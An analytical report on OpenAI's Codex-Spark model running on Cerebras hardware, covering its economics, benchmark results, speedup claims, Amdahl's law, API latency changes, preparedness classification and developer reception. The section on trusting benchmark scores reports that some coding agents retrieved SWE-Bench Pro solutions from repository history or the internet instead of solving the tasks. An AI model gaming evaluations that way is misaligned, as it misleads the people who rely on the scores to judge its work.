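Prefill gains less from the wafer than decode does, because arithmetic is usually what limits it. The WSE-3 also has less arithmetic capacity than its specifications suggest. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops (125 million billion operations per second), but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* points out that this figure is for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Xie and colleagues say Cerebras assumes the chip can skip seven out of eight multiplications, and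 they put its speed without skipping at 15.6 petaflops. The Next Web's figure for the Turbo implies about 12.5 petaflops for the original.

This reverses a comparison by Kundu and colleagues, who used the advertised 125 petaflops per wafer and credited a rack of two CS-3s with 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as a rack of 24 B200s. Without skipping on either side, the two wafers reach about 31 petaflops and the 24 GPUs about 54. Kundu and colleagues estimate that the CS-3 rack costs $5 million and the B200 rack $1.5 million, with similar power use. For prefill, the GPUs therefore offer more arithmetic for less than a third of the price.

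He and colleagues also found that the WSE-2's energy use compared better with the A100's in decode than in prefill. In the kind of multiplication that dominates decode, the WSE-2 used as little as 1/22 of the A100's energy. In the kind that dominates prefill, it was about eight times as fast but used more than three times the energy. Cerebras says in its prospectus that its advantage is much greater in decode, and it has since begun to pair its machines with other companies' chips for prefill.

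The energy used per token depends on how many people share the machines. Three CS-3s draw about 75 kilowatts. If they write 1,000 tokens per second for a single user, each token takes 75 joules. With three users at the same speed each, a token takes 25 joules. These figures exclude cooling and assume that the machines draw full power throughout. More users would lower the energy per token further, but each needs space for a cache.

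The cost of memory matters more for large models. Xie and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek V4, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, needs 24 CS-3s to serve long coding sessions. They estimate the same money would buy five racks of Nvidia's latest Blackwell GPUs. The racks would have about 100 terabytes of HBM in total, while the 24 wafers have about one terabyte of SRAM. The GPUs could serve many more people at once, but each person would wait longer.

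### Why Codex-Spark was small

Codex-Spark probably didn't fit on one wafer. If it had 120 billion weights, as Xie and colleagues believe, it needed at least two wafers even at half a byte per weight. The one-wafer limit is therefore probably not the reason for its size, although it is a common explanation and a flagship model does exceed that limit.

Cerebras had already spread much larger models over many wafers. Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit weights needs at least 19 wafers, and it ran at 969 tokens per second more than a year before Codex-Spark appeared. In August 2026, the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol followed, running at up to 750 tokens per second. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) describes the same method, which keeps the weights in SRAM and pipelines the layers across wafers that hold 44 gigabytes each.

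Cost and supply explain the choice better. By the estimates above, one copy of GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed at least 28 wafers, and many more with room for users' caches, compared with three for Codex-Spark at the same precision. Cerebras began delivering capacity to OpenAI only on January 23, 2026, less than three weeks before the release. With few machines available, a small model could serve far more people than a large one.

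Cerebras also favored smaller models in its public service. In May 2026, the largest model in regular service there was gpt-oss-120B, and the largest in preview had 355 billion weights. Cerebras had withdrawn Llama 3.1 405B and had never offered DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2, two of the most popular large open models of 2025. Xie and colleagues suspect that Cerebras dropped the Llama models because of the cost of serving them. They also expected that OpenAI would have to charge a high price for any model with more than a trillion weights on this hardware, and that the model would write fewer than 1,000 tokens per second. GPT-5.6 Sol's speed three months later fit that forecast.

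## How well the smaller model coded

A small model lets more people share the same wafers, but it usually solves fewer problems. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, Codex-Spark solved 58.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5.3-Codex solved 77.3%. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests changes to existing software, Codex-Spark came within about six percentage points of the larger model's best score in roughly an eighth of the time.

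### What OpenAI disclosed about the model

OpenAI said Codex-Spark tended to make small edits and skip tests because it was tuned for speed. Each test run makes the user wait and gives the model more text to process, but running tests is also how an agent finds many of its mistakes.

OpenAI did not disclose how it trained Codex-Spark. A company can make a smaller version of a model by training a small model from scratch on similar data, by cutting parts out of the large model and retraining the rest, or by distillation, in which the small model learns to reproduce the large one's output. 新智元 calls Codex-Spark a distilled model, but OpenAI did not use that word in its announcement. Distillation is a reasonable guess because it is a common way to make small models. The size that Xie and colleagues estimate is compatible with any of these methods.

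### What the two benchmarks measure

SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of successive versions in which the newer one fixed a bug or added a feature. The agent starts from the older version and receives a description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests use.

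The agent then changes the code, and the evaluators run two groups of tests that it has not seen. Tests in the first group failed on the old version and should now pass. Tests in the second group passed before and should still pass if the change has not broken anything else. The score is the percentage of tasks the agent solves on its first attempt.

The full benchmark has 1,865 tasks, and OpenAI reports scores on the 731 that are public. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines in four files. Deng and colleagues left out edits shorter than about ten lines, which they considered trivial. As a result, the benchmark contains almost none of the small corrections, such as changing the spacing of a menu, that OpenAI designed Codex-Spark to make.

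Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, all written by hand, which include compiling programs, configuring systems and training small models. Each task has an instruction, a sealed-off software environment, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) explains that in the benchmark's standard agent, Terminus 2, the model repeatedly sends keystrokes to a terminal, reads the result and decides what to type next.

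Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must train a program to predict ratings from Yelp reviews. The finished file must be smaller than 150 megabytes, and the program must reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the agent has not seen. An agent gets credit for a task only if it passes every test, and the benchmark's score is the percentage of tasks solved.

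### The scores

The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* lists three Terminal-Bench 2.0 results from OpenAI. The scores correspond to about 69 of the 89 tasks for GPT-5.3-Codex, 52 for Codex-Spark and 41 for GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, an older small model that scored 46.1%. Codex-Spark's score was closer to the older small model's than to that of the larger GPT-5.3-Codex, and it failed nearly twice as many tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex. Each task has a time limit, so Codex-Spark's speed should have given it a slight advantage.

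OpenAI published a chart of SWE-Bench Pro results that plots each model's score against its estimated time per task at different levels of reasoning effort. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem in writing before it acts, so at higher effort it writes more tokens and takes longer.

As 新智元 reads the chart, Codex-Spark scored 47% to 51% in one to two minutes, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 51% in three minutes, 56% in nine and 57% in 16. The last figure matches the 56.8% OpenAI had published a week earlier for GPT-5.3-Codex at extra-high effort. The Decoder reads the times from the same chart as two to three minutes for Codex-Spark and 15 to 17 for the larger model, and describes their accuracy as similar.

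"Similar" overstates how close the scores were. The smaller model's 51% means about 373 solved tasks, and the larger model's 56.8% at full effort means about 415, or 42 more. The larger model also took about 14 minutes longer per task. Going from three minutes to nine added five points, while going from nine to 16 added only one.

Codex-Spark trailed the larger model by 19 points on Terminal-Bench but only six on SWE-Bench Pro. This may be partly because SWE-Bench Pro gives the agent detailed requirements, while Terminal-Bench often leaves it to work out the steps. Terminal-Bench tasks are also more varied, and a small model may know less about rarely used tools. Testing either explanation would require results for individual tasks, which OpenAI did not publish.

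Even 47% was a good score by the standards of a few months earlier. In September 2025 the best model that Deng and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 43.6% of the public tasks, and the open model gpt-oss-120B solved 16.2%. If Codex-Spark has the same architecture as gpt-oss-120B, as Xie and colleagues believe, it scored about three times as high without being much larger. Better training probably accounts for much of the difference, though Deng and colleagues also used a different agent and limited each attempt to 50 turns.

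### What "15x faster" meant

Many reports of the release said that Codex-Spark was 15 times as fast as GPT-5.3-Codex. The number came from the metadata of OpenAI's announcement page, not the announcement's text. The metadata, a short description that search engines and other websites display, included the phrase "15x faster generation". Product Hunt's launch listing, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*, repeated the phrase. OODA Loop's headline, *OpenAI’s new Spark model codes 15x faster than GPT-5.3-Codex*, changed "generation" to "codes", which a reader could easily take to mean that whole jobs finished 15 times as fast.

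Generation is only the writing of tokens. Turing College, a training company, puts GPT-5.3-Codex's writing speed at 65 to 70 tokens per second. Dividing Codex-Spark's 1,000 tokens per second by these figures gives

1,000 ÷ 70 = 14.3 and 1,000 ÷ 65 = 15.4,

so a ratio of 15 is about right for writing speed.

The day after the release, the developer Nicholas Van Landschoot objected that this was a poor guide to how much time a user would save. Van Landschoot used points from OpenAI's SWE-Bench Pro chart to compare the two models at reasoning efforts that gave them about the same score, and found that Codex-Spark was only about 1.37 times as fast.

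The two curves meet at about 51%. *An underbaked GPT-Codex-5.3-Spark review* points out that Codex-Spark at extra-high effort was level with GPT-5.3-Codex at low effort, so this is probably the pair that Van Landschoot used. With 新智元's rounded times, the calculation is

3 minutes ÷ 2 minutes = 1.5.

At a ratio of 1.37, Codex-Spark would take about 2 minutes 11 seconds when the larger model takes exactly three minutes, which fits The Decoder's reading of two to three minutes. The second decimal place means little, though, because if both times are rounded to the nearest minute, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.3.

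The same chart supports several other ratios, depending on which settings one compares:

| Comparison | GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex-Spark | Codex-Spark faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing speed only | 65–70 tokens per second | 1,000 tokens per second | about 15 times |
| Whole task, both at highest effort | 16 minutes, 57% solved | 2 minutes, 51% solved | 8 times |
| Whole task, both at lowest effort | 3 minutes, 51% solved | 1 minute, 47% solved | 3 times |
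| Whole task, equal score | 3 minutes, 51% solved | 2 minutes, 51% solved | 1.5 times (Van Landschoot: 1.37) |

Most of Codex-Spark's advantage in writing speed disappears when the two models are compared at equal scores. GPT-5.3-Codex can write at most about 12,000 tokens in three minutes, which Codex-Spark could write in 12 seconds. Yet Codex-Spark took about two minutes to reach the score that GPT-5.3-Codex reached in three. It must have spent the rest of those two minutes writing more tokens at its higher effort setting, or on parts of the job that faster writing does not shorten.

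Van Landschoot's comparison is the fairest one for a developer whose problems are like those in SWE-Bench Pro and who would accept a 51% success rate. It does not apply to a developer who needs a higher rate, because Codex-Spark did not reach one at any setting. It is also less informative about easy edits. If both models can rename a function correctly at their lowest effort, there is no reason to run Codex-Spark at extra-high effort, and the speedup is probably closer to the threefold figure in the table, or above it. Another user in Van Landschoot's discussion thread reported a fivefold speedup on about a dozen well-specified tasks, but compared Codex-Spark with Anthropic's Claude, not with GPT-5.3-Codex.

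Equal averages can also hide differences between tasks. Two models that each solve 51% may solve different halves of the benchmark, and a developer could take advantage of this by using both. Suppose the developer gives each task to Codex-Spark at its highest effort, and passes it on to GPT-5.3-Codex at its highest effort only if the first attempt fails. The average wait is then

2 + 0.49 × 16 = 9.8 minutes,

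compared with 16 minutes for the larger model alone. Together the two models would solve at least as many tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex does by itself.

But the developer has to notice when Codex-Spark fails. The benchmark's hidden tests catch failures automatically, whereas in real work someone has to read the code or run tests. If checking each attempt takes more than about 12 and a half minutes, trying Codex-Spark first saves no time, because about half the tasks need a second check.

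All the task times in these comparisons are estimates from OpenAI's four-term formula, which leaves out time spent in queues and time the user spends checking. An error in one of the assumed speeds would change every ratio in the table except the first.

### How far to trust the scores

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, estimates that about 30% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate them under a researcher's supervision, and separately asked five software engineers to review each one. The agents and the researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken.

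Some tests are too strict. They may require a function name that the instructions never mention, for instance, so a correct solution fails. Others are too lenient and let an incomplete solution pass. In the remaining cases, the instructions omit something that the tests require or point the model in the wrong direction. OpenAI had encouraged other developers to adopt SWE-Bench Pro but withdrew that recommendation.

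These faults may make the two models look more alike than they are. Both models fail a test that rejects correct solutions and pass one that accepts almost anything. If both models got the same result on every broken task, the six-point gap would come entirely from the other 70% of tasks, where it would be about 8.6 points (6 ÷ 0.7). The real effect could be larger or smaller, since a broken test can also favor one model by chance.

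Some agents looked up the answers to SWE-Bench Pro problems instead of solving them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its rankings for this reason. The tasks come from public projects whose later versions contain the solutions, so an agent can look for the fix in the project's stored history or download it from the internet. The Center for AI Safety describes both methods in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. To prevent them, it hid the history and blocked GitHub during its tests.

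The agent software also affects the score. CAIS ran GPT-5.4 mini, a later small model from OpenAI, on SWE-Bench Pro with two agents. The model solved 50.7% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex and 38.3% with Terminus 2. That difference is twice the gap between Codex-Spark and GPT-5.3-Codex. Both results were below the 54.4% OpenAI had reported for the model.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 had flaws in 28 of its 89 tasks, which its developers repaired in version 2.1. Some tasks depended on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or memory, and others had instructions that did not match the tests. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, running in Codex, scored 73.3% before the repairs and 79.1% after them. The 73.3% is four points below the score OpenAI published for version 2.0. With Terminus 2 instead of Codex, the model scored 64.7% on version 2.0.

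Comparing a Codex-Spark score from one source with a GPT-5.3-Codex score from another is therefore unreliable. Using the 64.7% figure, for example, would shrink the Terminal-Bench gap from 19 points to six. OpenAI's comparisons are more useful because they come from one company's tests, although OpenAI had an interest in making its new product look good. The Terminal-Bench gap of about 17 tasks is too large for the known faults to explain easily, but the SWE-Bench Pro gap is less certain.

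Many third-party pages list scores that contradict OpenAI's chart, and they rarely explain how they got them. Turing College, for example, lists about 72% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 56% for Codex-Spark on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI reports 56.8% for the larger model, so the 72% is wrong or comes from a different test, and the 56% listed for Codex-Spark is close to OpenAI's score for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Coding models have improved a lot since then. The best score on the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. In October 2026, Vals AI measured 87.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 87.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 2.1. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, scored 79.0% for about five cents per task. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same on the repaired benchmark, though with a different agent.

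The strongest models now do so well on these tests that their scores no longer clearly distinguish them. Terminal-Bench 3.0 was released in response, and GPT-5.6 Sol led at first with 34.4%. Luna scored 14.3%, although it had been within a few points of much stronger models on version 2.1. Developers have already moved on to version 4.1, where Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 each solve 65.8% of the tasks.

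### Why OpenAI saw little risk of serious misuse

A model that can repair software can also help someone break into it. OpenAI therefore tests new models for dangerous abilities before release, under rules set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The rules concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

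A model has High capability if it would significantly increase an existing risk of such harm, and Critical capability if it would create a new kind of risk. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in real attacks. In biology and chemistry, it reaches the threshold if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could have done using the tools of 2021.

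GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI based this on three tests, in which the model had to solve professional hacking puzzles, exploit known types of flaws in web applications, and carry out complete attacks on simulated company networks. It was the first OpenAI model to pass the threshold on all three.

The biggest change was in the simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, succeeded in eight. A scenario counted as a success if the model completed it at least once in 16 attempts. In one scenario, the model had to discover that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, figure out how it worked and use a flaw in it to take control of the server. Earlier models had managed this only when the testers gave them the necessary memory addresses.

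The classification was only a precaution, because OpenAI's tests had limits. The simulated networks were tidier than real ones and had no defenders to notice an attack and respond. The model also solved none of the multi-stage attack problems in a separate set from the security company Irregular. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less cautious in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

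OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology and chemistry, as it had other recent models. Because of these classifications, OpenAI could automatically send suspicious cybersecurity requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, and security researchers could apply for fuller access.

After its standard pre-release tests, which included some for cybersecurity, OpenAI concluded that Codex-Spark had no plausible chance of reaching High capability, so its framework did not require the extra safeguards for that level. The model still received the same safety training as OpenAI's main models, including training on cybersecurity requests.

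OpenAI gave no test scores to support this conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell how far below the thresholds Codex-Spark was. The Terminal-Bench results make the judgment credible for cybersecurity but provide no evidence about biology. Attacking a simulated network requires a long series of correct steps at the command line, where Codex-Spark was much weaker than GPT-5.3-Codex.

By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released later, had a High rating in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

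## Where the rest of the waiting time goes

At equal benchmark scores, Codex-Spark's 15-fold advantage in writing speed shrank to about 1.37-fold. OpenAI's four-term formula for task duration separates writing from the parts of a job that faster writing does not shorten:

duration = output tokens ÷ writing speed + prefill tokens ÷ prefill speed + tool time + network overhead

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of realistic values. Its logs cover about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Codex or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for their daily work. On average, the agent called the model 8.8 times and used a tool 10.8 times per request. A Codex model wrote an average of 415 tokens per call, and a typical call added about 900 tokens to the context.

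In a hypothetical task of about that size, the model is called ten times and writes 400 tokens each time, or 4,000 in total. The first prompt has 10,000 tokens and the later calls add 8,000 more, and the machine processes all this input at 10,000 tokens per second. The tools are quick and take 5 seconds altogether. The network and request-handling software add one second to each call.

| Part of the task | At 65 tokens per second | At 1,000 tokens per second |
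|---|---|---|
| Writing | 61.5 s | 4.0 s |
| Prefill | 1.8 s | 1.8 s |
| Tools | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Network overhead | 10.0 s | 10.0 s |
| Total | 78.3 s | 20.8 s |

Writing takes up 79% of the time at the lower speed but 19% at the higher speed, where network overhead takes the largest share, 48%. So when the model writes 15 times as fast, the task finishes 3.8 times as fast.

### Amdahl's law

This pattern is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. Speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time. If the part has a share *p* and becomes *s* times as fast, then

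speedup of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

In the example, *p* is 0.785 and *s* is 15.4, so the speedup is 1 ÷ (0.215 + 0.051), or about 3.8. Even if the model wrote instantly, the task would finish only 1 ÷ 0.215 = 4.7 times as fast.

The law applies neatly to a test Cerebras has published. On July 31, 2026, the company ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at medium reasoning effort, once on OpenAI's standard service and once on Ultrafast. The tasks came from GDP-Val, a benchmark of office work such as legal briefs and financial models. Cerebras reports that Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast with no loss of quality.

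新智元 describes a chart that breaks down the time. On six tasks where the two versions did equally good work, the standard service took an average of 7.7 minutes, including 7.5 minutes of generation. Ultrafast took 83 seconds, with 68 for generation and 15 for tool calls and other work. These figures fit the published result, since 7.7 minutes is 462 seconds and 462 ÷ 83 = 5.6.

Generation had a share of 97.4% and became 450 ÷ 68 = 6.6 times as fast. Amdahl's law then gives

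1 ÷ (0.026 + 0.974 ÷ 6.6) = 5.8.

This is slightly above 5.6 because the other work took 15 seconds on Ultrafast and apparently only 12 on the standard service. Rounding could explain the three-second difference, since the longer times are given to the nearest tenth of a minute.

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertises a speed up to 14 times that of the standard service. If generation had become 14 times as fast in this test, the tasks would have taken about 44 seconds, making them more than ten times as fast overall. The gap between 14 and 5.6 therefore comes mostly from generation, which sped up by less than half the advertised factor, and only a little from tools. The advertised figure is a maximum, and the chart's generation time may include prefill and the wait for the first token, which generating tokens faster does not shorten.

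Cerebras (2026) later reported a 6.9-fold speedup on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge in which generation takes most of the time. It is unclear whether the slower system was Sol's standard service or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which Cerebras had used in an earlier comparison on that exam.

Cerebras sells the hardware it was testing, and six tasks are a small sample. The tasks also suited fast hardware unusually well, because tools took up so little of the time.

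### What OpenAI changed around the model

Programs such as Codex use OpenAI's models through the Responses API. Before a request reaches the model, OpenAI's servers check that it is valid, convert its text into tokens, run safety checks and choose a machine. Yu and Nathan (2026) explain in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that this work was easy to overlook while models wrote about 65 tokens per second. At the target speed of 1,000 tokens per second, users would have spent too much time waiting for the ordinary processors that run the API.

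OpenAI began speeding up the API around November 2025. Its engineers kept converted text and model settings in memory, removed some intermediate services from the path of each request, and made some safety checks faster. The time to first token fell by nearly 45%, but that was not enough for Codex-Spark.

The remaining problem was that the API treated every request as new. After each tool call, Codex sent the whole conversation again, and the servers processed all of it again. (The KV cache does not solve this, because it saves work inside the model, and these steps come before the model.)

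OpenAI therefore replaced the separate requests with a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. An engineer built the first prototype by running a Codex agent overnight. It treated a whole task as one long response, and the server paused whenever the model called a tool and resumed when Codex returned the result. This design removed nearly all the repeated work, but developers would have had to rewrite their programs to use it.

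The released version keeps the old request format. Codex sends only the new material, such as a tool's result, along with the identifier of the previous response. The server looks up that response in its memory, where it also keeps the earlier messages, the tool descriptions and the converted tokens. Some safety checks need to read only the new text, and the server can finish tasks such as billing while the next request is under way.

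The saved state belongs to a single connection and is lost if that connection breaks. According to OpenAI's developer guide *WebSocket mode*, the server may be able to reload the conversation from permanent storage, but more slowly. If the developer has chosen not to let OpenAI store responses, the request fails and the program has to send the full history again.

OpenAI also rewrote key parts of its inference stack, the software that runs the models, and changed how Codex starts a session so that the first text appears sooner. When it released Codex-Spark, OpenAI said the combined changes had cut overhead per round trip between Codex and the server by 80%, overhead per token by 30% and time to first token by 50%. The 50% figure probably includes most of the earlier 45%, so the two should not be added together. OpenAI did not publish the times in seconds, so it is hard to say how much a user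 would notice.

In the hypothetical task, an 80% cut would reduce network overhead from 10 seconds to 2. At 65 tokens per second, the total wait would fall by 10%, from 78.3 seconds to 70.3. At 1,000 tokens per second, it would fall by 38%, from 20.8 seconds to 12.8.

Overhead per token matters for a similar reason. At 65 tokens per second, the software has about 15 milliseconds to pass each token to the user before the next one arrives, but at 1,000 tokens per second it has only one millisecond. Yu and Nathan report that Codex-Spark reached bursts of 4,000 tokens per second, so the new software could handle more than the model's usual speed.

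The time to first token may matter most. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex users waited 3.1 seconds per call before the model began to write, and that it then wrote at a median of 61 tokens per second. The median call produced 184 tokens, which takes 3 seconds at that speed. Writing at 1,000 tokens per second would shorten such a call from 6.1 seconds to 3.3, and also halving the initial wait would shorten it to 1.7.

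These changes outlasted the model that prompted them. In February, OpenAI made WebSocket the default connection for Codex-Spark only and said that the other models would follow soon. In March, it removed the model-specific settings from Codex's code, so that Codex used WebSocket with any provider that supported it. By late April, most of Codex's API traffic went over WebSocket, according to Yu and Nathan. It is still optional for other companies' programs, and OpenAI's current guide demonstrates it with GPT-6.2 Astra.

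### Why agents gain more than chatbots

A WebSocket offers almost no benefit for a single chat reply, because the reply needs only one round trip, the server has no earlier response to reuse, and opening the connection takes a little time. An agent that makes 50 tool calls one after another needs about 50 round trips, so saving 0.8 seconds on each would save 40 seconds.

Resending the history also takes more data as a task goes on. If each turn adds 4 kilobytes, the tenth request contains 40 kilobytes and the first ten together contain 220. Thirty turns add up to 1,860 kilobytes, more than eight times as much for three times as many turns. With a WebSocket, the same thirty turns need only 120 kilobytes. These amounts are small for a good internet connection, but the servers also have to process the text each time.

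OpenAI's guide says tasks with 20 or more tool calls finish up to about 40% faster. The team behind Cline, another coding agent, measured gains of about 15% on simple tasks and 39% on complex ones, according to InfoQ's *Stateful Continuation for AI Agents*.

InfoQ also describes its own test, which used three coding tasks and simulated tools. With GPT-5.4, the average time per task fell 29%, from 40.8 seconds to 28.9, and the program sent 82% less data.

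The WebSocket connection may not account for all of the time saved. The time to first token fell by only 0.14 seconds per turn, or about 1.5 seconds over a typical task, while the total time fell by 11.9 seconds. The program also received 29% less data from the model in the WebSocket runs, which suggests that the model wrote less. With only three runs per setting, that difference could easily be chance.

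### When tests take longer than writing

No change to the chip or the API makes a developer's own tools run faster. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical task also asks for a test run that takes one minute. The slow version then takes 138.3 seconds and the fast version with reduced overhead takes 72.8, so the fast version is 1.9 times as fast, down from 6.1 times without the test run. If the agent has to run the tests three times before they pass, the ratio falls to about 1.3, not counting the extra calls to the model.

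Coding agents often rerun the same tests. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 144 software tasks with two models. The agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of tasks with one model and 97% with the other. Tests took 73% of the time spent on shell commands with the first model and 45% with the second.

Together, tools took an average of 20% of the working time with the first model and 35% with the second, not counting start-up. The share in individual tasks ranged from zero to 86%. By Amdahl's law, a task at 86% would finish at most 1.16 times as fast, however quickly the model wrote. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found an average share of 39% across three coding benchmarks, which would limit the speedup to about 2.6 times.

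The share can be higher still in other kinds of work. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten agent applications. In five of them, tools and other components outside the language model took at least as much time as the model. In an agent that does machine-learning research, running the experiments took 90% of the time.

In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, tools took up about 60% of the time that agents spent on requests, but the median request needed only 0.3 seconds of tool time and 28.8 seconds of generation. Commands that ran for more than a minute made up 4% of tool calls and 85% of tool time. A faster model would therefore make most requests much shorter but would do little to shorten the longest ones.

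Codex-Spark avoided many of these waits by running tests only when asked, but this often just postponed the wait, because the developer still had to run the tests later.

Developers also spend much of a session reading, thinking and typing. Zhu and colleagues found a median pause of 1.4 minutes before a user's next message. Even with each pause capped at an hour, people accounted for 64% of session time, tools for 21% and generation for 14.5%. Instant generation would have shortened the sessions by about a seventh if nothing else had changed.

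## What developers used it for and why it was retired

To take advantage of the speed, some developers began giving searches and small edits to Codex-Spark and kept a larger model for planning and harder code.

Willison ran the pelican test on Codex-Spark before the release, and the model drew an orange duck whose body merged with the bicycle's seat and frame. He still expected the model to be very useful in hands-on sessions with many quick rounds of changes.

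### A fast helper for slower models

The developer Ryan Vogel divided his work among three models, according to 新智元. GPT-5.4 planned, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote the code, and Codex-Spark explored the existing code, searched documentation and gave second opinions. Vogel found this more efficient and cheaper, and it was the first time he had worked without one of Anthropic's Claude models.

Exploring code suits a fast but weaker model because mistakes are usually quick to correct, while a mistake in the plan can waste hours. If Codex-Spark names the wrong file, the larger model opens it, finds the function missing and queries Codex-Spark again.

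Jason Liu, who wrote Instructor, a library for getting structured data from language models, ran twenty Codex-Spark sub-agents at once to search files. He then declared retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) dead. In RAG, a program splits documents into passages, indexes them, and adds to the model's prompt the passages that best match a question. The index must be updated whenever the files change, and a search can miss a passage that uses different words from the question.

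Sub-agents need no index, because each can search some of the folders with ordinary commands, read the promising files and report back. Each also has its own context window, so twenty of them can hold 2.56 million tokens in total, and the limit of 128,000 tokens matters less. Liu's verdict probably goes too far for collections of millions of documents, where a fresh search for every question would be slow and expensive even at this speed. Soon afterwards, Liu joined OpenAI's Codex team.

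A guide Daniel Vaughan published in March recommended a similar split within a single job, with Codex-Spark making single-file changes that were easy to check and the full model handling steps that involved several files, including a final security review of all the changes.

Turing College's *Codex 5.3 vs. Codex Spark* (2026) describes a trial in which both models built a browser-based snake game. GPT-5.3-Codex took six minutes and made no mistakes. Codex-Spark took 50 seconds, but its game had a one-pixel gap in the left wall and a restart button that leaked memory. Turing College then described both faults to GPT-5.3-Codex, which fixed them in 40 seconds. Together the two models took 90 seconds instead of six minutes, but someone had to find the faults before GPT-5.3-Codex could fix them, and a one-pixel gap is easy to miss.

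Some subscribers valued Codex-Spark because it had its own rate limit, so they could switch to it when their main allowance ran out. By September, the allowance for OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was very tight, and a well-known developer who posts as Chubby asked for a "GPT-6-Spark" with a separate allowance. 新智元 thought the few people who regretted the retirement would miss the extra allowance more than the model.

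### Complaints

Codex-Spark's context window filled up quickly. One developer hardly used the model in several fairly large projects because even analyzing logs or getting to know the code filled the window and forced a new conversation. Turing College puts GPT-5.3-Codex's window at more than 400,000 tokens, over three times the size of Codex-Spark's. At 1,000 tokens per second, Codex-Spark could also fill an empty window with its own output in about two minutes, while a model writing 65 tokens per second would need 33 minutes.

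The model also lost track of instructions. In Turing College's tests with chains of dependent steps, Codex-Spark dropped important constraints after six to eight steps, while GPT-5.3-Codex followed plans of more than twelve steps. Small differences in reliability compound over such a chain. For example, if a developer forbids database changes and a model has a 95% chance of complying at each step, it has a 66% chance of completing eight steps without a violation. At 99% per step, that chance rises to 92%.

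Other users reported malformed tool calls. An agent can run a tool only if the model's request has the right form, usually JSON, a text format with named fields. A request to edit a file might need the file's location, the old text and the new text. If the model leaves out the location, the agent returns an error. Codex-Spark could try again almost immediately, but every failed attempt used up more of its context window.

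Turing College also collected reports of the model inventing API endpoints, the addresses that code uses to reach another company's service. An invented endpoint can do more harm than a malformed tool call, because the code looks right and fails only when someone runs it.

This evidence is all anecdotal. Turing College sells programming courses and wrote about the model two days after its release. The later press reports may not be independent of that article. Both 新智元 and 林 (2026), in *速度不敵智慧？*, say the model invented endpoints, produced unreliable JSON and had trouble with long tasks, much as Turing College had in February. Both also quote a developer, argofowl, who found the model fun but unusable and had not used it for months. 吕 found opinions more divided, with some developers praising the model's speed at mechanical jobs such as refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what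 it does).

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of Codex-Spark that randomly assigned developers the fast or the slow model and measured how long they took to produce correct code on the same tasks. Without one, OpenAI's benchmark scores are the best evidence of quality. The 19-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is consistent with the complaints about long tasks.

### Faster than anyone can read

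At 1,000 tokens per second, a model writes about 750 English words per second. Adults read ordinary prose at around four words per second and check code more slowly. Even GPT-5.3-Codex, at 65 tokens per second, wrote about 12 times as fast as people read. Since nobody could keep up with either model, the extra speed only shortens the wait for the finished output.

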